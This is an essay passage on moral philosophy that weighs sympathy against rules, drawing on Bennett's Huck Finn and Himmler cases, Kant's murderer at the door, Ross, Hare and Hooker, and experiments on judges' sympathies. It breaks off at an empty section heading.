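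### Michael Slote's modern version

The philosopher Michael Slote has tried to base morality on empathy more directly. According to Frazer, Slote thinks that approval is the warmth observers catch from people who care about others, and that disapproval is the chill they catch from people who are indifferent. Slote wants to use these reactions to explain what "right" means, so they have to come before any judgment that an act was right, or his argument would be circular. He can't use Smith's kind of approval because it is already a moral judgment.

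Slote applies the same idea to laws and customs, which he considers just if they reflect empathic concern in enough of the people who make and maintain them. On this view, cruel rules exist because their makers didn't empathise with the people who would suffer under them. The difficult case is religious persecution by people who sincerely want to save their victims' souls. Slote answers that such persecutors don't try to see things from their victims' point of view.

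Slote's claim that persecutors lack empathy is probably true of many of them. But an inquisitor could vividly imagine a heretic's terror and still order the torture because he believed hell would be worse. If Slote replied that anyone who does this must lack empathy, his claim would be true by definition and would no longer explain anything.

Frazer objects instead that disapproval often isn't chilly, since people who hear about deliberate cruelty tend to get very angry. Another objection is that Slote judges people by their motives alone, although most people react differently to a careless driver who kills someone and an equally careless one who gets home safely. Frazer's most important objection is that concern for everyone doesn't settle what to do when people's interests conflict. A clerk might care deeply about both the woman at the counter and the claimants waiting for replies to their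 letters, and still not know whose case to deal with first. Frazer thinks Smith does better here, because Smith's spectator also judges whether people's resentment at their treatment is justified.

### Huck Finn and Jim

The best-known argument for listening to sympathy is in Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Bennett asks what happens when sympathy conflicts with a bad morality, by which he means only one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. He uses "sympathy" for every kind of fellow-feeling, including pity and a reluctance to bring misfortune on someone.

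His main example is from Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy from Missouri in the days of slavery, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they get close to a place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He feels he is helping to take away the property of a woman who has never harmed him. Then Jim says that he means to free his wife and children too, and will arrange to steal the children if their owner won't sell them. Huck is horrified, because that man has never harmed him either.

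Huck decides to turn Jim in and immediately feels "light as a feather". As he sets off for the shore in a canoe, Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend, and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick, but he still thinks he has to do it. Then two slave-hunters stop him and ask the colour of the man on the raft. He tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says, "He's white." Afterwards he is ashamed and thinks he has done wrong.

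Bennett points out that all the arguments in the episode favor betraying Jim. Huck can cite ownership, honesty and what he owes Miss Watson, and he has only a sick feeling and what he takes to be a failure of nerve to set against them. Defenders of rules want people to keep to their principles when someone's words or tears tempt them not to, but if Huck had done that, Jim would have gone back into slavery.

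Huck concludes that morality isn't worth the trouble, and decides that from now on he will do "whichever come handiest at the time". Bennett thinks this will turn out fairly well, because Huck's sympathies are kinder than the principles he learned. But he also thinks it is a mistake, because people need principles for when they are angry, depressed or wrapped up in themselves, and their sympathies aren't working. Kant makes much the same point with his example of the grieving man.

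### Is Huck responding to a reason?

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly draws a different lesson from the same episode. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) sets out her reading and then argues against it. Arpaly thinks that during their journey Huck has taken in a lot of evidence that Jim "is a person, just like him", without consciously thinking about it. In the chapter before he meets the slave-hunters, for example, he finds himself apologising to Jim, which Arpaly calls unthinkable in a society that treats black men as subhuman. On her reading, when Huck can't bring himself to betray Jim, he is responding to what makes the betrayal wrong, though he couldn't say what that is.

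Arpaly contrasts Huck with Ron, a Jewish extremist who wants to kill a woman called Tamara and holds back only because she is Jewish. Ron does the right thing, but Arpaly thinks that he, unlike Huck, deserves no credit, because Ron's reason has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

If Arpaly is right, sentimentalists have a good answer to Kant's complaint that sympathy leads to right acts only by luck. Huck's feeling would be a way of noticing something that contradicts his principles, and it would deserve some trust for the same reason eyesight does.

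Clarke replies that Arpaly and Bennett both ignore the end of the novel. Jim is a prisoner in a farm cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. But Tom wants an escape like the ones in adventure stories, and Huck goes along for three weeks. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with spiders, snakes and rats. Huck raises some practical objections but shows no pity, and he is delighted with how well the candlestick works.

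Huck's sympathies are patchy even on the raft. He feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children, but expresses no sympathy for the children or their mother. Clarke concludes that Huck's principles have shaped his sympathies, which makes his sympathies a poor check on his principles. Near the end, Huck explains Jim's goodness by deciding that Jim is "white inside", which makes an exception for one man and leaves Huck's views on slavery unchanged. Clarke suggests that when Huck lied to the slave-hunters, he may have sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than most slaves got. This reading explains the lie as well as Arpaly's does, and the later cruelty much better.

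Clarke acknowledges that Arpaly could say Huck recognised Jim's humanity on the river and then lost sight of it. Perhaps he did, but nobody should rely on a perception that disappears as soon as Tom Sawyer proposes a game. Clarke seems to be right about the novel as a whole, but Bennett needs only the smaller claim that on this one occasion sympathy prevented a betrayal that Huck's principles required. Clarke accepts that sympathy helped Huck resist his conscience there.

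Clarke's own remedy is conscious deliberation. Huck knew that abolitionists existed, and he could have tried to find out why they thought slavery was wrong. But Huck does deliberate on the raft, and all his deliberation tells him to turn Jim in. More of it would have helped only if he had started to count Jim's suffering as a reason, and it is hard to see what would have made him do that if he had felt nothing for Jim. (All of this is about a boy in a novel, of course. Only experiments could show how far real people's sympathies follow their prejudices.)

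### Did Himmler feel sympathy?

Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals about the extermination of the Jews, Himmler said that most of them knew what it meant to see a hundred corpses lying together, or a thousand. He told them that they had endured this and, with some exceptions, "remained decent fellows", and that it had made them hard. Bennett takes the speech to show that Himmler felt sympathy that conflicted with his moral principles, and that he overrode the sympathy. In support, Bennett quotes Himmler's physician, Kersten, who reported that Himmler called the killing "a great burden for me to bear". Himmler also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a divided mind.

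The evidence that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims is weak. In the same speech he said that what happened to a Russian or a Czech didn't interest him "in the slightest", and that he cared whether other nations starved only so far as Germany needed slaves. In the passages about killing Jews that Bennett quotes from the speech, Himmler talks about what the killers had to endure and never mentions the victims' suffering. His other remarks are also about protecting SS men from becoming either "heartless ruffians" or nervous wrecks. He came closest to expressing sympathy in the conversation with Kersten, when he conceded that the Jews would suffer greatly, but he went straight on to talk about the curse of greatness and his own burden.

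Someone who hates looking at corpses isn't necessarily concerned about the people who died, and Himmler's remarks fit personal distress better than sympathy. He also had an obvious motive for flattery, since his listeners' revulsion might have made them stop, and he was telling them it proved they were decent. Himmler's stomach trouble could have had many causes, and Kersten's explanation is only one man's interpretation. So the speech looks more like self-flattery than a record of real sympathy, though nobody can rule out that he felt some pity. It may be better evidence of how his audience felt, since he would have had little reason to praise them for enduring something none of them found hard.

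Sympathy did not protect the millions of people Himmler killed. Either he felt it and acted on his principles despite it, or he cared nothing for his victims and was still able to admire his own sensitivity.

### Jonathan Edwards on hell

Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century Calvinist minister in New England, was one of America's first serious philosophers. He believed that human beings deserve to suffer in hell for ever. He argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, and that any crime against God is infinitely bad because God is infinitely excellent. Eternal suffering, which he described as "no more than infinite", was therefore a proportionate punishment.

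In one sermon, Jonathan Edwards compares the sinner to a spider, or "some loathsome insect", held over a fire. In another, he says that the saints in heaven will hear the damned shrieking and rejoice. His reasons are that seeing other people's misery makes one's own happiness feel greater, and that it wouldn't be fitting for the saints to pity the damned when God doesn't.

Bennett calls Edwards's morality worse than Himmler's, although Edwards did not himself inflict the torments of hell. Bennett is interested in Edwards's apparent lack of conflict. Edwards writes as if people could adjust their pity to suit an authority, and Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in his life.

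Edwards may instead have begun with as much pity as anyone and gradually lost it because of his beliefs. His sermons are evidence of what he taught, but they can't show which of these happened. The second possibility is worse for sentimentalists, because if a doctrine can destroy the feelings that would have counted against it, people who accept it can't rely on those feelings to notice that something has gone wrong.

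### No blank cheque for sympathy

Bennett says he doesn't give his sympathies a "blank cheque". In one of his examples, a sick and frightened child clings to its mother and screams when she tries to hand it to the doctor. If she acted on her sympathy, she would hold the child close and keep the doctor away, and that might well be wrong.

Bennett also thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, and that someone who did should not have let the ghastly things he saw turn him into a pacifist. But he admires the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him against the principle that it is sweet and right to die for one's country. Bennett offers no general test for when feeling should change a principle, as it did for Owen, and when the principle should hold.

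Bennett sees a difficulty in drawing a moral from his cases. His readers already reject slavery, genocide and eternal damnation, so they can easily see that Huck, Himmler and Edwards should have listened to their sympathies or had stronger ones. But nobody can coherently call the morality they currently accept bad. Huck couldn't, which is why he thought he was being weak. Bennett thinks the most people can do is assume their morality could be improved and keep their sympathies sharp enough to put pressure on it, which is already a compromise between rules and feeling.

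Bennett's cases show that a sincere conscience doesn't stop people from doing terrible things, but they don't show that people can use sympathy to identify their bad principles, because he chose cases in which sympathy leads to the conclusion his readers already accept. The mother in the doctor's surgery feels sympathy just as strongly, but the principle it conflicts with is sound.

### Religious children and God's commands

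Edwards thought that God wanted damnation because it was right, not that it was right because God wanted it. Psychologists have asked religious children about this distinction, using simpler examples such as stealing.

In *God's Word, Religious Rules*, Nucci and Turiel (1993) interviewed 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10, 12, 14 and 16 about four moral rules and seven nonmoral religious rules. They asked whether religious authorities could change each rule, whether it applied to people outside the religion, and whether the act would still be wrong if God had said nothing about it. They repeated the basic design with 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children. They also asked 64 Dutch Reformed Calvinist children whether God's command could make a harmful act right.

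The children generally thought that moral rules applied to everyone, and that breaking them would be wrong even if God had said nothing about it. They defended these rules by talking about justice and people's welfare. Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, cites Nucci's later account of this research, which covers children aged 9 to 17. Over 90% said that moral offences were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them. Of the reasons the children gave, 40% of the Mennonites' and 75% of the Jewish children's were that the act was hurtful or unjust. Kunzman adds that children who mentioned harm often mentioned God's law as well.

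The 90% figure covers what children think when God is silent, not what they would think if God commanded people to steal. Accounts of their answers to that second question differ. *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality* (Reinecke and Solomon, 2023) reports that the children in this research thought stealing would still be immoral. Kunzman calls the answers ambiguous. Cathy, 10, said that stealing is wrong because it hurts people, but that it would be acceptable if God said so. Faith, 17, treated God as a higher law but was uncomfortable with the idea of a God who commanded theft and murder. When the interviewer asked whether killing would be all right if God were a different kind of God, she said, "That changes the whole thing. So, I don't know."

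Kunzman thinks the question caused Faith's confusion. These children believe that God is perfectly good, so a God who commands murder isn't the God they believe in. Their answers are therefore little evidence of how they would treat a command they thought was real. Kunzman concludes that their morality is only partly independent of their religion.

Reinecke and Solomon asked 129 American children aged 4 to 9 whether God could change moral rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as the rule against calling someone a mean name. Children of all ages tended to say that God couldn't, although the older ones were more confident than the younger ones that God could change physical facts and more controversial moral rules. Reinecke and Solomon also describe a 2018 study by Srinivasan and colleagues in which Hindu and Muslim children said that parents, priests and gods couldn't change rules such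 as the one against hitting.

These findings fit the sentimentalist view that people don't get all their morality from authority. They don't show that the children relied on sympathy, since a child can work out that stealing hurts people without feeling anything for the victim. The children could also be mistaken. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* points out, evidence that someone is making a moral judgment isn't evidence that the judgment is true.

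Stealing, hitting and murder are also easy cases, because the children's religions already condemn them. Asking about a harm that a child's own scripture seems to require would be more revealing. Edwards believed in a standard of justice independent of God's will, as many of these children seemed to, and he was sure that eternal torment was just by that standard.

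## Views that combine rules and feeling

Most moral philosophers want people to follow general rules, but also think people should sometimes break or change one. It is hard to say when, and who should decide. Kant made the problem famous in 1797 by arguing that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding.

### Kant on lying to a murderer

Kant was answering the French writer Benjamin Constant, who thought that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it, and that no one has a right to a truth that harms others. In Constant's example, a murderer asks whether the friend he is chasing has taken refuge in our house. Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on Kant's essay, traces the example to Augustine, who told of a bishop hiding a man from the emperor's messengers. The bishop said that he would neither lie nor betray the man, and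 he held to this under torture. Kant rules out this refusal by supposing that the householder has to answer yes or no.

In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, Kant agrees that the lie does not wrong the murderer, who is forcing the householder to speak, but he thinks it wrongs humanity in general. Contracts work only if people can believe each other's declarations, and a liar does what he can to make declarations worthless. He thinks "even the least exception" would make the laws of contract uncertain and useless.

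Kant also holds liars responsible for whatever happens next. Suppose the householder says the friend is out, and the friend has in fact slipped out unnoticed, so the murderer turns back, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant would let a court blame the householder for the death, because neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house if the householder had told the truth. But if the householder tells the truth and the murderer finds the friend inside and kills him, Kant calls the death an accident and doesn't blame the householder.

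This story doesn't help Kant much. The truth is far more likely than the lie to get the friend killed, and Kant can blame the liar but not the truth-teller for bad luck only because he has already decided that the lie is wrong. His remaining argument is about contracts. According to Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie reviewed essay*, Kant means that a system of rights can't allow false statements where people are entitled to rely on true ones. He isn't claiming that one lie would actually stop people trusting contracts. But it is hard to see why a murderer should be entitled to rely on what the householder tells him. Timmermann, in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (2025), calls the argument "woefully inadequate" and says that Kant adapted it from a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis.

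Kant's worry about exceptions is more persuasive. He says that anyone who wants to consider possible exceptions before agreeing to speak truthfully is already a potential liar. People who may make exceptions can also be talked into them. In another of Kant's examples, a servant says his master is not at home, and the master slips away and commits a serious crime that the guard sent to arrest him would have prevented. A useful test for any view that permits the lie combines the two examples, so that the friend is really a criminal who has persuaded the householder that the guard outside is a murderer.

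### Kantian ways out

Some of Kant's admirers excuse the essay as a lapse. H. J. Paton blamed it on Kant's bad temper at 73. Others point to Kant's lectures of the 1770s, in which he called a lie "a weapon of defense" against someone who forces out the truth to misuse it. Timmermann objects that Kant later changed his theory. In the 1770s he thought lying broke a tacit social contract, but by the 1790s he thought people owed truthfulness to themselves, whoever they were talking to.

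Wood relies on a technical meaning of "lie". In Kant's legal writings, an untrue statement is a lie only if it violates a duty of law. Such a lie is usually a false "declaration", such as testimony under oath or a promise in a contract. A stranger who intends to kill somebody can't normally demand a declaration, but Wood admits that Kant accepts Constant's assumption that the murderer in this case can.

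Varden (2010) also reads the essay as about law, not ethics. On this reading, Kant is asking how the courts of a just state should treat the householder, and his main point is that they can't punish someone for telling the truth. Varden adds that the Nazis were not a public authority in Kant's sense, so people who hid Jews had no duty to tell them the truth. This removes the essay's most repellent application, but not the original problem. As Timmermann says in reply to a similar reading by Otfried Höffe, Kant thinks that breaking a duty of law is also morally wrong, and he condemns lying just as firmly in his ethics.

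In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) proposes changing Kant's theory. As Korsgaard understands Kant's universal law test, an action passes if it would still achieve its purpose if everyone did it. A false promise to repay a loan fails, but a householder's lie to a murderer looking for his victim passes. The murderer assumes that the householder doesn't know his plan, so he would believe the lie even if everyone always lied to murderers.

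Kant's other main test, the formula of humanity, forbids using people merely as a means. Korsgaard thinks every lie fails it. Nobody can agree to a deception while it is going on, because a person who knows about it isn't deceived, and the liar treats the other person's reason like a machine. She concludes that the formula of humanity is an ideal for ordinary life. People may depart from it when keeping to it would make them "a tool of evil", but they may never violate the universal law test. The householder may therefore lie, and should, both to help his friend and because he owes it to himself not to let a murderer exploit his honesty. He may also regret the lie, since he has had to fall short of an ideal he accepts.

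Korsgaard admits that this has an awkward consequence. If a philanthropist looking for deserving people pretends to be taking a survey, the universal law test also permits someone who has seen through the pretence to lie to get money. Korsgaard can say only that there is no good reason to tell this lie, and that it would be better to let the philanthropist know he has been found out. Timmermann asks about the opposite case, a murderer who arrives openly, waving a sword. It would be strange if people could lie only to murderers who hide their intentions. Korsgaard had addressed this in a footnote, where she says that the householder should refuse to answer an open murderer but may lie in self-defence if forced to answer.

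On Korsgaard's view, the householder decides whether he is dealing with evil, so the criminal who calls the guard a murderer can probably get the householder to lie for him. Tears wouldn't be enough, because Korsgaard allows exceptions only in response to someone else's wrongdoing, and great need alone doesn't justify one.

### Ross's conflicting duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), lists several basic duties: keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring others. He calls them prima facie duties, meaning that people should fulfil each one unless another is more pressing in the circumstances. He groups truthfulness with keeping promises because he thinks that people who enter a conversation implicitly promise not to lie.

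Someone using Ross's method works out which duties apply and then studies the situation until they reach a "considered opinion" about which matters most. The householder has a duty to be truthful, though surely a weaker one than usual, since the murderer forced the conversation on him. He has a much stronger duty to protect his friend, so he lies. Samuel Johnson reasoned the same way in the eighteenth century. Timmermann quotes him as saying that truth matters enormously, but one is "under a previous obligation not to betray a man to a murderer".

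In Ross's theory, a duty still matters when another duty outweighs it. People who break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress should feel compunction and try to make it up to the person they let down. Ross also thinks that doing slightly more good does not justify breaking a promise. If keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for another, he thinks it should be kept.

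Ross thinks only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise, but he has no formula for how much larger. He thinks the general duties are as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic, but that a verdict on a particular act is only a probable opinion, like the judgment that a poem is beautiful on the whole. If utilitarians object that this leaves people without a principle to decide by, he replies that utilitarians have the same problem, because they have to weigh goods as different as knowledge and pleasure.

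In Ross's theory, the person acting decides every exception, and nobody else can check how they weighed the duties. That leaves a lot of room for manipulation. A criminal only has to make his danger seem more pressing than the duty to be truthful, and a tearful claimant can try the same on a clerk. Ross's advice to study the facts first helps if there is time. He thinks people grasp moral principles by reflection, so he doesn't tell them to go by their feelings. His theory combines rules with judgment, and sympathy mainly draws attention to someone's need.

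### Thresholds

Threshold deontologists keep a rule even when breaking it would do more good, until the harm from keeping it passes a certain level. Unlike Ross, they don't weigh the two sides below that level. The level can vary from rule to rule. Saving one life is probably enough to justify a lie, so the householder may lie to the murderer, but a threshold deontologist might require thousands of lives to be at stake before allowing anyone to torture a prisoner.

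Korsgaard criticises the common-sense version of this idea, that people may depart from their ordinary rules when the results of keeping them would be "very bad". People have to work out for themselves how bad that is, and it is hard to explain why very bad results justify breaking a rule if slightly bad ones don't. A threshold deontologist can answer that slightly bad results do count, but not enough. The exact threshold still looks arbitrary, because someone who would permit torture to save a thousand people has to explain what is different about saving 999. There may be no sharp line, only a range of unclear cases. Many useful distinctions are vague in this way, but people under pressure will be tempted to think their own case is just bad enough to justify breaking the rule.

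The person acting usually has to judge whether the threshold has been reached, though a law could give that decision to a court. Either way, a high threshold shuts out most ordinary pleading. A clerk who would waive a deadline only to prevent a death has no reason to listen to most sad stories. A manipulator therefore has to exaggerate the stakes. It is very effective for the criminal to lie that the guard is going to kill him, or for an interrogator to lie that thousands will die unless he can torture a prisoner.

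### Hare's two levels

R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), argued that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, considered impartially. In daily life, at what he called the intuitive level, he thought people should follow fairly simple principles, learned so thoroughly that it feels bad to break one, instead of trying to calculate which act is right. At the critical level, they think about consequences to choose these principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could do all his thinking at the critical level, and a "prole" who could only follow principles. He thought real people have something of both.

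The householder has principles against lying and against abandoning his friends. These conflict when the murderer asks his question, so he has to think critically, but not for long, because a death is so much worse than a lie. He would have done better to settle the matter years earlier and learn a principle that made an exception for murderers.

Hare's householder makes the exceptions himself, preferably in advance. Hare knew that people under stress lack information and easily persuade themselves that their own case is special, so he wanted them to do most of their critical thinking when they were calm. Smith recommended general rules for much the same reason. Thinking in advance protects the householder well when someone has foreseen the case. In an unforeseen case, he must judge whether to stop trusting his principles, and a skilled manipulator will try to convince him that he should,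 leaving his learned hatred of lying as his only immediate defence.

### Hooker's disaster clause

Hare used rules mainly to help people make decisions, while Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, uses them to define what is wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he specifies that the overwhelming majority of each new generation, perhaps about 90%, would have to accept the rules. If he assumed that everyone would accept and obey them, the code would not need rules about punishment. He also takes into account the burden of teaching the code, which keeps it fairly short and simple.

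Hooker's code includes a rule against lying, but it also requires people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. What counts as a disaster depends on which rule they would be breaking, since it takes less to justify a lie than an injury to an innocent person. The murder of a friend is presumably bad enough to justify a lie, so the householder ought to lie.

The householder still has to judge whether he is facing a disaster, even though he can't rewrite the code to suit himself, and the criminal can exploit that judgment just as he could exploit a threshold. But Hooker has a principled way of choosing where to draw the line. He can ask which version of the disaster rule would do most good if people learned it, given that some will abuse it. He accepts that the line may still be vague. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule consequentialism, disasters, demandingness and arbitrary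 distinctions*, considers whether this is a problem for the theory and, according to Hooker, concludes that it isn't.

### Rule worship and collapse

In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused of "rule worship" those who define right action by rules. He imagined a rule that gives the best results in 99 cases out of 100, and someone who knows they are facing the hundredth. If they follow the rule anyway, they cause avoidable misery. Smart thought this was superstition, because the rule was meant to prevent misery. He didn't object to rules of thumb for people who were in a hurry or couldn't trust their own impartiality.

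A rule-consequentialist could add an exception for the hundredth case. But the same reasoning supports an exception wherever the rule gives less than the best result. With enough exceptions, "don't steal" forbids stealing only when stealing would do less good than some alternative. Critics say that rule-consequentialism then collapses into act-consequentialism, and the rules are just a complicated way of judging each act by its results.

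Hooker replies that he is asking what would happen if people learned and accepted the amended rule, whereas the critics are asking what would happen if people complied with it perfectly. A rule with endless exceptions would be very hard to teach. People would also be tempted to convince themselves that an exception applied whenever stealing suited them, and nobody could feel sure of keeping their property. The best code therefore has few exceptions, and sometimes forbids the act that would do the most good. If clerks had to waive a deadline whenever that would do slightly more good, everyone who filed late would offer a sad story. The sympathetic judge in the earlier exemption example did more harm than the strict rule for the same reason.

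Hooker's reply to the collapse objection is convincing, but he has to accept part of Smart's charge. The disaster clause covers only cases where keeping a rule would do enormous harm. In less extreme cases, people must sometimes keep a rule even though breaking it would do more good. Critics call this incoherent in a theory that chooses rules for their results. Hooker answers that his theory doesn't require people to produce as much good as possible. They may follow the rules because they want to act in ways they can defend impartially and think rule-consequentialism best explains which rules are impartially justified.

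Hooker concedes that this answer is weaker if the argument for the theory starts from the idea that only results matter. Smart held that idea, so the answer wouldn't have satisfied him. But much of the force of Smart's example comes from assuming that the person knows for certain that breaking the rule is better. Householders and clerks hardly ever know that, and some of those who feel most certain do so because a skilled liar has just persuaded them.

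### Bennett's check by sympathy

Bennett wants people to live by principles but keep control over what those principles are, partly by checking them against their sympathies and revising them. When Huck Finn gave up on principles, it never occurred to him that he could change them instead. He could have decided, for example, that nobody can own Jim, so helping Jim escape isn't theft.

The check works through experience, when people act on a principle, see what it leads to, and sometimes feel such pity or revulsion that they can't go on believing it. Bennett's example is again Wilfred Owen, whose poem against the ideal of dying for one's country describes a soldier who was too slow to put on his gas mask. Owen watched the man choke and kept seeing it in his dreams. A householder who had grown up with Kant's rule might likewise stop believing it with the murderer in front of him. He would then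 need a better rule, perhaps that nobody owes the truth to a person who will use it to kill.

On Bennett's view, each person revises their own principles, which can make them harder to manipulate. A clerk who feels sorry for one late claimant would have to ask whether to accept forms from everyone in that position. But a manipulator who does change someone's principle gets much more than a single exception. Wartime propagandists tell atrocity stories, true and false, to change people's principles in this way.

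A bigger problem is that Bennett says "the pity or revulsion or whatever" a person feels can make a principle impossible to hold. Suppose a man believes in leaving harmless neighbours alone, then learns that the two men next door are a couple, and is so disgusted that he gives up that principle. He has gone through the same steps as Owen and ended up with a crueller principle. Bennett can reply that he was recommending sympathy, not disgust, but he would still have to show that sympathy is the better guide.

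Ross faces a version of the same problem. He treats the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, and rejects a conviction only if it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. But such people have often shared a prejudice, and reflecting together didn't always remove it.

Keeping feelings out may not be possible, especially if the philosopher Shaun Nichols is right that moral judgment depends on rules backed by feeling. So all these views need a way to decide which feelings should lead people to revise a rule. Pity seems a better candidate than disgust because it is at least about somebody's suffering. But that is a weak reason to trust pity if people feel it mainly for those who resemble them, or if any competent liar can evoke it. Philosophers can't find out whether either is true through thought experiments.

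## Whether rules keep feeling and manipulation out

Judges are a good test of whether rules protect people from their own feelings, because they spend their careers applying rules to people they might pity or dislike. American federal judges swear to "administer justice without respect to persons", and most say they can put their feelings aside. When senators asked Supreme Court nominee Elena Kagan whether a judge should ever rely on feelings in a very close case, she replied that "it's law all the way down".

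Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested this on about 1,800 judges in the United States and Canada. Between 2008 and 2013, they handed out short made-up cases at 18 training sessions for judges before explaining their research. Each case had at least two versions, with the same legal question but a different person in court. A judge read only one version, answered anonymously, and didn't know that others in the room were reading about someone else.

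### A father and a hired killer

In the forged-visa case, 508 judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man who bought a fake US visa and pasted it into his genuine passport had forged an identification document. Half of them read that he was a father who wanted to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. The other half read that he was a killer hired by a drug cartel to track down someone who had stolen its money. His reason for coming has no bearing on the legal question, but 44% of the judges who read about the father ruled against him, compared with 60% of those who read about the killer.

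The federal judges in this group also chose a sentence, and the law does allow them to consider motive when sentencing. Those who decided that the act wasn't forgery gave the father an average of 2.9 months and the killer 5.3. These judges could legitimately act on their pity in the sentence, but according to Wistrich and colleagues, their pity still affected how they read the law.

Experienced judges were swayed no less than new ones. The gap between the two men was 16 percentage points among experienced judges and 13 among newly appointed or elected ones, who were harsher on both men. But a gap of that size suggests that most judges would have ruled the same way on either man, even though the experimenters had made the two as different as they could.

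The marijuana case produced a bigger gap. A driver was caught with a small amount of the drug, and the law gave him a defence if a doctor "has stated" under oath that it was likely to help him. He got the statement only after his arrest, and the 138 judges had to decide whether that was too late. They dismissed the charge 54% of the time when the driver was an unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures who was on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend, and 84% of the time when he was a 55-year-old accountant dying of bone cancer.

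Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials dismissed the charge at nearly the same rate for both men, 74% and 76%. This is weak evidence that specialists learn to ignore the defendant, because there were only 36 of these judges, and the New York judges, who also sat in a criminal court, had the widest gap of all, at 38% and 81%.

### Students, debtors and polluters

In another experiment, 231 Minnesota judges considered a city's policy of strip-searching everyone who entered its jail. The person suing claimed the policy was unconstitutional for all arrestees, so it shouldn't have mattered who that person was. Half of the judges ruled for a man who had attacked a shop clerk with a razor blade, and 84% ruled for a 19-year-old student whom police had arrested at a protest over tuition fees.

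Some of the judges read that the plaintiff was also suing on behalf of other arrestees. This made no difference to the man, who won 51% of the time, but the student's success rate fell to 65%. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the wording made judges picture the other people in the jail, most of whom probably seemed more like the man than the student. If so, a simple reminder of other people partly corrected for the judges' sympathies, as Hume wanted his general point of view to do. The evidence is only suggestive, though, and an earlier version of the experiment didn't work. In it, 60 Ohio appeal judges read about either an armed robber or a Catholic nun, and the robber did slightly better, though the difference could easily have been chance.

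The bankruptcy experiment used 201 specialist judges, more than half of those in the country. A debtor had run up $3,276 on a new credit card during a trip to Florida, and the bank argued that this was fraud because the debtor knew the money could never be repaid. When the trip was a spring-break holiday, 32% of the judges cancelled the debt, compared with 52% when it was to look after a mother with cancer. Sympathy may explain the difference, but someone who looks after a sick parent may also seem more likely to have meant to pay.

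That excuse doesn't apply to the drug-test experiment, in which judges read about an employer who tested a ferry-terminal janitor and then searched his locker. They had to decide whether his job was dangerous enough to others to justify a random test, and what the search found had no bearing on that question. Yet in the three groups of judges who read the stronger version, 42% admitted the evidence when it was a marijuana joint, and 56% did when it was $15,000 worth of heroin and a list of contacts at a high school.

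The last experiment tested loyalty more than pity. State judges had to set punitive damages against a businessman who had dumped poison in a lake. Their median award was $1 million when he was from their own state and $1.5 million when he was from another.

### How much room the law left

In all six experiments, the judges could rule either way without ignoring the law, because Wistrich and colleagues chose closely balanced questions or vague legal tests. They conclude only that feelings influence judges when the law is unclear. They think few judges would deliberately defy a clear law. Psychologists who study wishful reasoning have similarly found that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would convince an outsider.

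A judge deciding what counts as "forging an identification card" has much more room for interpretation than a benefits clerk applying a sixty-day deadline, because day sixty-three is late whoever is asking. The experiments therefore don't show how often feelings affect ordinary cases, most of which are easier. They may exaggerate the effect because they used extreme characters, or understate it because nobody cried in front of these judges. They also can't show whether petitioners could double a judge's mistakes, as the earlier exemption example supposed, because most of the questions had no agreed right answer.

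In *Why Choose?*, the law professor Terry Maroney accepts most of the results but rejects the choice between law and feelings. She argues that the experiments tested only the "affect heuristic", psychologists' name for answering a hard question with a quick sense of liking or disliking. Emotions are more complicated than that, and often involve judgments that people can put into words, examine and correct.

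Maroney's example is a judge sentencing a drug addict who wants to recover, and whose children will go into an underfunded foster-care system if he is jailed. To pay for drugs, he defrauded an elderly widow, who lost her home and describes this to the court in tears. A conscientious judge will feel several things at once, each for a reason, and has to find a sentence that takes them all into account, which quick liking or disliking can't do. Maroney also points to judges who openly defend emotion, including Justice William Brennan, who credited his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) to empathy for people who might wrongly lose their welfare benefits. His feelings helped create a rule that gave recipients the right to a hearing before their benefits were cut off.

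Maroney is right about sentencing, where the law requires judges to consider the person. Her argument helps much less with the forged visa, because no amount of reflection makes a daughter's illness relevant to whether a document is forged. Her partial answer is that the experimenters deliberately left the judges with no clear law to follow. A judge who chooses the more merciful of two defensible readings hasn't broken any rule. But the father and the killer did the same thing, and the judges read the law differently for each. Someone would have to compare many judges' decisions to see the unfairness.

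### Precedent against sympathy

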